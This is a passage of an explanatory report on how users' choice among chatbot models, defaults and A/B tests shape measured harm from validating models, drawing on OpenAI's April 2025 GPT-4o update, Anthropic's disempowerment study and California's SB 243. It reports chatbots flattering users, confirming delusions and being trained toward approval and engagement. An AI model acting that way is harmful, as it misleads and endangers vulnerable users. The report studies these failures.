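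In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results from long simulated conversations about mental health that the company had designed to be difficult. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no corresponding increase in undesirable replies in its experiments with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The scores don't measure how often replies break the policies in ordinary use, because ordinary conversations are much easier than these.

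The same document includes separate tests for users under 18, a first for OpenAI. On hard cases involving eating disorders, GPT-5.6 Sol met the company's standards for teenagers 80.8% of the time, compared with 63.5% for its predecessor. So OpenAI does report on a vulnerable group separately when it tests models. But as far as its published documents show, it has not reported how often signs of distress occur among each model's users. In the invented service, a figure for all users would include the 517 harms, and test scores would show the validating model's manner, but nobody outside the company could connect the two.

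### A rising trend in conversations with Claude

The best public evidence on change over time comes from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead people to adopt false beliefs, hand over their moral judgments or let the AI make important personal decisions for them. A language model rated each conversation so that the researchers didn't have to read users' messages.

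Researchers examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found the most serious kind of reality distortion, such as confirming a user's delusion, in 0.076% of them. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. They estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 and 300,000 such conversations daily.

The overall rates combine very different uses. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If a million more programmers started using Anthropic's models, the overall rate would fall without any user becoming safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also handled about 60% of the December conversations, so the figures for that month mostly reflect one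 model.

To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary chats. They had more than 500,000 of these from between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users were vulnerable also became more common.

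Disempowerment potential rose partly because people rated more conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships. But it also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics can't explain all of it. This check doesn't rule out a change in users, because more of the conversations about relationships could come from people in crisis even if the share of such conversations stayed the same.

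The researchers couldn't tell whether the user mix or people's behaviour had changed. They suggest that users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. They think it unlikely that people in general became more vulnerable. Improvements in the models could also have contributed. Suppose that 4 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a new model prevents half of those complaints, 4 of the remaining 75 conversations are disempowering, so the share rises from 4% to 5.3% with no extra cases.

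The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If the models alone had caused it, we would expect a sudden jump, but it happened over several months. The gradual rise could reflect people slowly discovering a model that suits them, or users growing more comfortable with chatbots in general. The study didn't track users across conversations, so a thousand users with one worrying conversation each would look the same in its data as a hundred users with ten each.

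Sharma and colleagues also expect rates to differ between companies because models behave differently and attract different people. A ranking of chatbots by rate of disempowerment would therefore have the same flaw as the factor of 33 in the invented service.

User satisfaction would be an even worse warning sign than a prevalence figure. People gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was below average mainly when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted. If more vulnerable people moved to a model that confirmed their delusions, its average rating could go up.

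### What California will count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run "companion chatbots" to report some of these figures to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. The office will publish data from the reports. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. That may include general chatbots like ChatGPT, since the exceptions cover only narrower products, such as customer service bots and some video game characters.

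Each company must report how many times in the previous calendar year it referred a user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, and describe its procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The report may contain "only" this information, so it must give a count for the whole company and cannot break it down by model, age or any other characteristic. Companies may publish such a breakdown elsewhere.

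The law doesn't require reporting the number of users either, so readers can't turn the count into a rate unless they find that number elsewhere. They also can't tell whether 1,000 referrals went to 1,000 people or to 100 people ten times each.

A high count of hotline referrals could mean that many users are in distress, or that the company is good at noticing distress. Choice makes the count harder to interpret if models refer users at different rates. Suppose 1,000 users a year each mention suicidal thoughts once. The restrained model refers 90% of those who use it to a hotline, and the validating model refers 50%. If all 1,000 use the restrained model, the company reports 900 referrals. If 400 of them move to the validating model, it reports 740. The count falls by 18% because 160 fewer people receive a hotline number, although just as many are in distress.

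An earlier draft of the law would have come closer to measuring the problem. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject first. The draft also required regular independent audits. Both counts would still have covered the whole service, but the number of times a chatbot raises suicide unprompted doesn't depend on how many distressed people use it in the way the number of referrals does. The final law requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but not to report the results.

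## Why can an A/B test misjudge a model that users will be free to choose?

Companies rely heavily on A/B tests to decide whether to release a model. These tests assign users to models at random, which keeps self-selection out of the comparison but also removes the sorting that will happen once users can choose a model themselves.

### What random assignment estimates

Suppose the invented company had tested its validating model before offering it. For a week, one random group would get only that model and another only the restrained one, and 2% of the users in each group would be vulnerable. With the validating model, 0.109% of users would come to harm, compared with 0.040% with the restrained one. The test would correctly estimate the average effect, which is the difference of about 7 people in 10,000.

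An analyst who then applies that effect to the 1.4% of users expected to pick the validating model will predict about 10 extra harms a week. The actual number is 121, because 29% of those users are vulnerable rather than 2%.

The earlier formula for extra harms can be split to show what the analyst left out. If $\bar{u}$ is the overall uptake and $\bar{a}$ is the average effect, then

$H = N\left[\bar{u}\,\bar{a} + \mathrm{Cov}(u,a)\right]$

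The first term is the analyst's 10 harms. The second is a covariance, which is positive if the groups that choose the model more often are also the groups it harms more. Here it adds the other 111 harms. Users in the test didn't choose their model, so the results contain no information about this term.

The covariance could also be negative. Suppose only 0.2% of vulnerable people picked the validating model, perhaps because they had learned that reassurance makes them worse, while 1.4% of other people did. Total uptake would hardly change, but the model would cause about 3 extra harms a week instead of the predicted 10. An A/B test can therefore make an optional model look more dangerous than it will be. If both groups chose the model at the same rate, the analyst's prediction would be right.

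*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar limit in work on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A test's design fixes how many people are in each group, so the test can't show whether a change will attract more users. For the same reason, it can't show whether the change will attract different users.

### How many users a test needs

Two random groups will always differ a little by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. They also usually want 80% power, which means that if there is a real difference of a given size, they would detect it four times out of five. If the true rates of harm are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

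$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$

users. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The company could use this to plan the test above, or a different one in which one random group gets the menu with both models and the other gets only the restrained model.

| Comparison with the restrained model alone | Weekly rates of harm | Users needed in each group |
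|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the validating model | 0.109% and 0.040% | 24,000 |
| Users may choose, and 1.4% pick the validating model | 0.052% and 0.040% | 490,000 |
| Users may choose, and 0.1% pick the validating model | 0.0405% and 0.0396% | 84 million |

The second test needs about twenty times as many people as the first because 98.6% of those who see the menu stay on the restrained model and dilute the result. Its two groups would include almost all of the service's users. The third row assumes roughly the same uptake as GPT-4o had in January 2026. That test would need 168 million users, and very few companies have that many.

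These numbers are for a one-week test. A four-week test would need about a quarter as many users if the weekly risks stayed the same. If the company noticed only half of the harms, it would need twice as many users. The tests would also hurt people, with about 17 extra harms expected in the first and 59 in the second.

An A/B test can detect popularity more easily than harm. With 9,800 users in each group, a company could reliably detect a rise in the daily return rate from 50% to 52%, but it would miss the validating model's average harmful effect more than half the time, even if it counted every harm.

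An effect on a small subgroup is easier to detect if the company knows who belongs to it. Among vulnerable people, the validating model raises the weekly risk from 1% to 4%, and about 420 of them in each test group would be enough to detect that. A test with 24,000 users per group already includes 480. But the company would have to identify them before the test, for example with a questionnaire. If it instead searches the results afterwards for any subgroup that fared badly, it risks false alarms. With 20 separate subgroups and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

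Even if a test accurately measures a model's effect on vulnerable people in general, the result may not apply to the vulnerable people who would choose that model. Only a fifth of them choose it in the invented service, and in a real service those who choose it could be the ones validation affects most.

### Who is in the test

Short A/B tests over-represent frequent users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 200 users, half of whom visit every day and half of whom have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors. The bias shrinks slowly as the test runs longer, roughly halving each time its length doubles.

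For a chatbot, this bias could make the average effect look larger or smaller than it is. If heavy users are more likely to be harmed, as the OpenAI and MIT trial weakly suggested, a short test will overstate the average effect. But some people may turn to a chatbot only when they are desperate, and a short test would miss many of them. A person who opens it on one day in thirty, at random, has a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

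People also leave during a test. Suppose 1,000 users get a flattering version of a chatbot. Of these, 600 like it and would rate it 8 out of 10, while 400 find it grating and would rate it 4, for an average of 6.4. If half of the annoyed users quit before the survey, the average among those who remain is 7.0. A plainer version that everyone rates 6.8, and that nobody abandons, would lose the comparison even though users like it more on average.

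*The Online Laboratory* (2010) points out that two groups can, by chance, lose the same number of people while losing different kinds of people. For example, people who object to flattery might leave one version and lonely people the other. Equal dropout counts therefore don't show that the remaining groups are comparable.

A company can partly deal with this by counting everyone it originally assigned. That works for visits, because users who leave can be counted as making zero visits, but not for measures that exist only when a user does something. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) gives an example from Snapchat, where people who never use the camera have no figure for how slowly it responds. If a new version changes who uses the camera, the two groups' figures describe different kinds of users, even when the groups were assigned perfectly at random.

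The same thing can happen with a chatbot's replies about suicide, which can be scored only if the user raises the subject. If a warmer version leads more people to confide in it, including some with milder troubles, the two versions will be scored on different conversations. The warmer one could then score better without handling any given conversation better.

The user mix can also keep changing after the test ends. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of a recommendation service. New users arrive in every period, and existing users are more likely to leave if the recommendations suit them badly. In one simulation, a new algorithm is 75% better for a smaller, badly served group and 6.25% worse for a larger, well-served one.

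By Ma's formulas, the new algorithm raises average quality from 62.5% to 63.7% in a one-period test and lowers the share of users who leave from 14.1% to 13.6%. But average quality eventually settles at 61.1%, and the service ends up with 3.5% fewer users. The gains in the smaller group come quickly, while the larger group shrinks slowly because its members rarely leave, so the number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period.

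Ma's paper is theoretical and contains no data from a real service, but a chatbot that became more validating could plausibly follow the same pattern. Within weeks it might keep more users who like praise, and over many months it might lose those who want criticism.

### The length of a test

There is good evidence that short tests mostly don't mislead companies in practice, though this is disputed. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and in a survey of 13 organisations most ran for two weeks or less. Yet the experts largely agreed that effects rarely switch between good and bad over time. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the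 time.

The exceptions, however, look a lot like flattery, because they often involve content that people like at first but later value less. When YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures a month later, but less active after two years.

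Effects on whether people keep using a service also develop slowly. On social media, a change in what people see can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds smoothly, a two-week test would capture little more than a quarter of the total.

Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only to say that they may have a similar problem. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that they do, because the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots faded over the month while sadness at the end of conversations grew. A company that tested these chatbots for two days would have seen most of the appeal but little of the sadness.

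Longer tests have their own problems. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn of survivorship bias in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*. This bias arises when the users who remain at the end of a test differ from those who began it. An apparent long-term effect may come more from this difference than from the product.

### What counts as success

Before a test, the company has to decide what would count as a good result. Kohavi and colleagues call this the overall evaluation criterion, and they show that an obvious choice, such as queries or revenue per person, can favor a worse product. When a bug in one Bing experiment gave people very poor search results, queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

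They recommend making the number of visits per user the key measure instead, arguing that satisfied people come back more often. This makes sense for a search engine, because someone who gets bad results can easily use a competitor next time, and few people use a search engine for companionship.

People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it. The return rate rises if a man comes back every night because he no longer talks to his friends, and falls if a woman gets good advice, makes up with her sister and has nothing more to ask. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure to the New York Times, saying that returning users show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is probably true of most users, so the measure looks reasonable as an average. But if dependence is concentrated in a small group, it shows up as a small gain for the company.

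### The update of April 2025

OpenAI faced all of these problems when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Engineers had built many candidates for the update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

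OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A user whose delusion was getting worse could have produced good results on all of these measures. At the time, the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

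HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off, pushed too hard to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's account is milder. It says that some testers thought the model felt slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody formally flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

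The company had good numbers, but a few specialists were uneasy. It went with the numbers and began releasing HH to users on Thursday 24 April. Everyone had it by the next day.

Users began complaining immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, known as GG, and the rollback took about a day.

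People in the A/B test had liked HH, but the most vocal users hated it. Flattering answers may win a single side-by-side comparison but become tiresome with repeated use. Or users might have preferred HH on average while a minority strongly disliked it. OpenAI has not published enough about the test to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

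The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI had trained HH partly to win users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval. More of the same data would have made the company more confident without making the test a better safeguard.

Training this way brought large rewards. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote someone who worked on GPT-4o calling the rise in daily users "a 'wow' bump". According to further passages from the article, which appear in notes by ziyunli, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user preferences had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff had warned that overusing such data could make the model unsafe.

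### What a better test would have missed

OpenAI intended HH to be the default for everyone, so the average effect was the right thing to estimate. The failure came from measuring the wrong outcomes and had little to do with self-selection. If OpenAI had counted signs of distress in a large enough test, it might well have caught the problem. It could have tested half a million people, who would have been 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

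Self-selection became important in August 2025, when GPT-4o stopped being the default and became an option for subscribers. Even a perfect A/B test in April could not have predicted who would choose the model once it was optional, or how it would affect them.

Even a better test would have compared HH only with the alternatives, and the existing default, GG, was itself sycophantic. After the complaints about HH, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, and those included GG. If GG and HH had harmed people equally, a test between them would have shown no difference in harm. OpenAI kept GG as the default because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available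 for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

A test of a week or two would also have missed harm that takes longer to develop. Someone who becomes wrongly convinced over two months that he has discovered a new branch of mathematics may look like an enthusiastic user for most of that time.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testers. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and improving its A/B tests, but it didn't say which outcomes the improved tests would measure. Its first account also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that becomes tiresome but would do less for people who remain satisfied with a model that is hurting them.

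Two of the other remedies reintroduce selection. One was an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try a model before its release. These volunteers may differ from other users in how much praise they want, so their opinions can't replace those of a random sample. The other was to let people choose among several default personalities, since a single default could not suit 500 million people. If users can pick a personality, assigning it to them at random no longer shows the effect of offering it.

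The pressure to bring people back every day continued. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by year's end. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman asked staff in December for "better use of user signals" and believed by then that the company had dealt with the worst effects of such training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* cites a report by The Information that engagement was taking priority in the final stage of training and that some employees objected. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on both sycophancy and user retention.

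## How do defaults, menus and prices change who chooses which model?

A company that offers a validating model can make it the default, list it in a menu, hide it in the settings or charge for it. These choices change how many people use the model, and can also change what kinds of people use it.

### The strength of defaults

People often keep the option already selected for them. In one comparison of new employees, 86% joined a retirement plan when enrollment was the default, but 50% did when they had to sign up, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021).

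*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. In each, some people got an option unless they declined it (opt-out), while others got it only if they asked for it (opt-in). Uptake averaged 0.68 standard deviations higher under opt-out. For yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged 27 percentage points.

The results behind that average varied widely. The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. Defaults had a stronger effect when people took them as a recommendation or saw them as what they already had. Both could apply to chatbots, since a new user may assume that the default is the model the company thinks best, and someone who has talked to one model for a year may feel that it is theirs.

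Journals may prefer to publish studies that find an effect, which would make such averages too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and estimated that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Adding eight such studies would raise the average to 0.80. But they advise caution, partly because one of their checks can be misleading when results vary this much.

Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) averaged more than 450 effects from over 200 studies and found a mean effect of 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.43 in the corrected data. Nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, had the largest effects.

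In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that allows for unpublished results. The overall average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The average for structural nudges fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from 0 to 0.43, and they called that evidence undecided. The structural average was 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study.

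Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that many readers have drawn the wrong conclusion from this. The method used by Maier and colleagues assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies that almost as many nudges backfire as work, yet 91% of the observed estimates are positive. Researchers may not have published the failures, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Even under the fitted bell curve, the nudges that work as intended have an average effect of 0.26.

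Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may be effective. They didn't analyse defaults separately, so their correction doesn't refute the 27-point figure. But it is a reason not to expect an effect that large from any particular default, and *The Limits of Defaults* notes that more recent studies found smaller and less consistent effects.

### How many chatbot users change anything?

The best figures for chatbots come from a post Altman made on X three days after the launch of GPT-5, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Before the launch, people who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one themselves. Afterwards, GPT-5's router could pick one for them. Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1% to 7%, and that among Plus subscribers it rose from 7% to 24%.

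Usage therefore grew at least sevenfold among free users and more than threefold among subscribers once software chose the model. But this was a comparison of two periods, not an experiment, and people were trying out a new product. Subscribers could also still select the reasoning version manually, so the 24% includes both their choices and the router's. Altman also had a reason to stress the increase. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) describes his post as explaining why subscribers faced tighter limits.

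People who stay on a default may not know about the alternatives, may not bother to switch, or may like what they have. The router's later history suggests that many free users liked the faster model. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for users on the free and Go plans and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reports that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. The company also had a financial motive, because reasoning models cost more to run.

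OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people use ChatGPT's personalities or its warmth control. The nearest figures come from Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, which had three modes called Balanced (the default), Creative and Precise. Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin estimated that 60 to 70% of people used Balanced and about 15% used each of the others, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023). So roughly three in ten moved away from the default on this simple menu. Balanced was also the fastest mode, so we can't tell how much of its popularity came from being the default.

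Settings that are harder to find probably get less use. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked American users of ChatGPT in spring 2025 whether they knew about ChatGPT's memory bank, a list of stored facts about the user that they could inspect and edit. They found that 68% did not know it existed. Among users whose memory bank already had something in it, 55% did not know.

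### Fewer choosers, more strongly selected

If a company makes its validating model harder to reach, fewer people will choose it, but vulnerable people may make up a larger share of those who do.

Suppose that each person has some taste for validation and chooses the model if that taste exceeds the effort of getting to it. Taste follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for most people and 1 for the 2% who are vulnerable. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then at effort $e$ the vulnerable share of choosers is

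$v(e) = \frac{0.02\,[1-\Phi(e-1)]}{0.02\,[1-\Phi(e-1)] + 0.98\,[1-\Phi(e)]}$

For a service with a million users, 20,000 of them vulnerable, this gives:

| Effort | Choosers, share of all users | Vulnerable choosers | Other choosers | Vulnerable share of choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 10,000 | 155,500 | 6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3,170 | 22,300 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.18% | 455 | 1,320 | 26% |

Raising the effort from 1 to 2 deters 86% of the other choosers but only 68% of the vulnerable ones. Most of the others wanted validation just enough to make the original effort, so a small obstacle stops them. The share of vulnerable people who still choose the model falls at each step, from half to about one in 44.

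As effort rises, the model's total harm therefore falls while its harm per user rises. Suppose the model adds the same risks as in the invented service described earlier, 3 percentage points a week for vulnerable people and 0.01 for everyone else. It causes about 316 extra harms a week at effort 1, 97 at effort 2 and 14 at effort 3, but the extra harms per 1,000 users rise from 1.9 to 3.8 to 7.8. A company that hid the model would prevent most of the harm, but the model's harm per user would be about four times higher.

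The size of this effect depends on how much more strongly vulnerable people want validation than others do, and the gap of 1 is invented. The difference between very anxious adolescents and the rest, estimated earlier from Kim and colleagues' data, would be a gap of about 0.6 on this scale. With that gap, the vulnerable share would rise from 4% at effort 1 to 11% at effort 3. With a gap of 0.2, it would rise only from 2.7% to 3.7%, and with no gap it would stay at 2%.

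### Evidence from health insurance

Nobody seems to have tested how defaults, menus and prices affect who chooses which chatbot, but economists have studied a similar question in health insurance. Sick people tend to want insurance more than healthy people, so an obstacle to getting it should deter healthy people first.

When Massachusetts stopped automatically enrolling some people in a health plan, they had to pick one themselves. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that this extra step reduced enrolment by 33% and disproportionately kept out young, healthy people. An earlier version, *Reducing Ordeals through Automatic Enrollment* (2023), estimates that the step deterred as many people as a 57% rise in premiums would have. *Automatic Choice and Health Insurance Market Outcomes*, which covers the same insurance exchange, reports that new members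 who joined only through automatic enrolment had medical costs 43% below average.

*The Role of Behavioral Frictions in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment and Risk*, by Domurat, Menashe and Yin, reports an experiment in California that tried to make enrolment easier by varying the letters 87,000 households received. Reminders of the deadline raised enrolment by 16%, and the letters lowered the average medical risk of those enrolled by 5.1%. The extra members must therefore have been more than a third cheaper to insure than the others.

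So the effort result holds in a real case as well as in the arithmetic. But the Massachusetts step also disproportionately kept out poor people, which is one of several reasons the result might not hold for chatbots.

### When effort selects differently

In the example, everyone faces the same effort, but a price of $20 a month is trivial for some people and out of reach for others. If vulnerable users have less money, a price may exclude them faster than it excludes people with a mild taste for validation.

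Hidden menus favour people who like exploring software. Suppose changing a setting takes 3 units of effort for most people but only 1 for the technically minded tenth of users, and vulnerable people are as likely as anyone to be in that tenth. About nine in ten of the people who choose a model would then be technically minded, and 8% would be vulnerable instead of 26%.

Distress can also increase the effort of finding the model. Someone with severe depression may never reach the settings page, though someone in a manic episode may willingly spend hours there. If being vulnerable adds exactly 1 to the effort, it cancels the stronger taste, and the vulnerable share stays at 2% however well the company hides the model. If it adds more than 1, vulnerable people will be under-represented. No one has measured these differences among chatbot users.

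The effort of switching concentrates vulnerable people on the validating model only if users start on a different one. If they start on the validating model, the same effort keeps ordinary users there too, so vulnerable people make up a smaller share of its users.

Handel's *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013) shows that workers at a large firm tended to keep the health plan they already had after the firm changed its plans. He compared two groups of about 1,500 employees with almost identical demographics, which he describes in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). One group joined in the year that premiums rose and chose a plan for the first time. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of its members already had the comprehensive plan, which they would keep unless they switched. The newcomers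 were much less likely to choose that plan.

Staying in the same plan cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. It also kept people in the comprehensive plan who would have left if they had reconsidered. Handel estimates that helping everyone choose better would have made adverse selection substantially worse, further concentrating the people who are expensive to insure in the comprehensive plan.

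A chatbot company can change which users each model has without the users doing anything. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT's menu, OpenAI moved subscribers who had selected "Latest" to the new model, but left those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol where they were. The subscribers whose settings kept them on the older model had therefore all picked it by name.

### Four ways to offer a validating model

A company could let a router assign a validating model, list it in a labelled menu, make each new user choose a model, or reserve the validating one for subscribers. No published experiment appears to have compared these four options, so most of the comparison has to be inferred from other kinds of choices.

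Users' taste and effort matter little when a router picks the model. Who gets the validating model depends instead on what they write and how well the software interprets it. A router could send a distressed person to the restrained model even if they would have picked the validating one, but a vulnerable user who writes only about recipes would get the same model as everybody else. OpenAI's router did something like this until December 2025, when the company removed the router, including its distress routing, for free and Go users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests. Altman's figures show that a router can greatly change which models people use, but they don't show whether it gives the right model to the right person.

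A labelled menu lets the user choose, and one option is usually the default. In August 2025, OpenAI offered GPT-5 in Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and Altman expected most people to want Auto (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). Those labels describe speed and effort. Labelling a model as quick to agree with users might help someone with health anxiety avoid it, but it might also attract someone who badly wants agreement. Bing's figures show how many people switched from its default, but not who they were, and no one seems to have tested different labels for the same pair of models.

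Requiring people to choose a model when they sign up removes the default. In an organ donation study described in *The Limits of Defaults*, 79% of people agreed to donate when they had to choose, almost as many as under opt-out (82%) and far more than under opt-in (42%). If chatbots work the same way, requiring a choice could put many more people on a validating model than an optional setting would. The closest test with chatbots is the blind choice in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, where just over half picked the sycophantic model. A choice made at sign-up can also last, as it did for the employees Handel studied, who kept plans that no longer suited them.

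A subscription adds a price, but most subscribers aren't paying for one particular model. Someone who subscribes only to get the validating model must want it a great deal, but someone who already subscribes for coding can try it at no extra cost. Subscribers may also be more used to choosing, since even before the router, 7% of them used a reasoning model each day, compared with under 1% of free users. Paywalls can also cover older models, as happened with GPT-4o. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that it happened again in May 2026, when OpenAI changed the default and let only paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant, for three months. OpenAI has not published how the people who kept either model differed from those who could not.

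The effort example shows roughly how much the three arrangements that leave the choice to users could differ. For the subscription, suppose that a fifth of ordinary users but only a tenth of vulnerable users subscribe for other reasons.

| Arrangement | Choosers, share of all users | Vulnerable choosers | Vulnerable share of choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required choice at sign-up (effort 0) | 51% | 16,800 | 3.3% |
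| Labelled menu with a restrained default (effort 1) | 16.5% | 10,000 | 6% |
| The same menu, for subscribers only | 3.2% | 1,000 | 3.1% |

The required choice and the subscription produce almost the same user mix, but the required choice puts nearly 17 times as many vulnerable people on the validating model. The subscription's numbers depend on who subscribes. If vulnerable people were instead twice as likely as others to pay, perhaps because they use the chatbot more, they would make up 11% of the choosers.

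## What do studies of recommender systems show about self-selection?

Researchers have barely begun to study who picks which chatbot, but they have spent years studying a similar question about recommender systems, the software that decides which videos, posts or search results a person sees. When someone watches extremist videos on YouTube, the site may have recommended them, or the person may have gone looking for them. Studies of YouTube since 2019 and of Google Search mostly suggest that people seek out such content themselves. Experiments with social media feeds complicate that answer, because what people look for can depend on what a system showed them earlier.

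### Who watched extremist channels

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,181 American adults who agreed to install a browser extension. From July to December 2020, the extension recorded the pages they visited and the recommendations YouTube showed them. Experts had classified some channels as extremist and others as "alternative", a milder category.

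Only 6.1% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. That 0.6% is about seven people, so the exact share is uncertain. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, extremist viewing averaged half a minute a week across all participants but more than an hour a week among the 0.6%.

Concentration alone isn't a sign of anything sinister, since 3.8% of participants accounted for 80% of the views of mainstream news channels. The extremist audience stood out for its hostile sexism, which most participants had answered questions about in 2018, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers' statistical model predicts almost no extremist viewing for people at the bottom of the scale and 51 minutes a week for people at the top, though the plausible range for those at the top runs from 7 minutes to nearly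 six hours.

About 85% of views of extremist videos on YouTube came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Subscribing is the closest thing on YouTube to picking an AI model, because a single click affects what the site recommends from then on.

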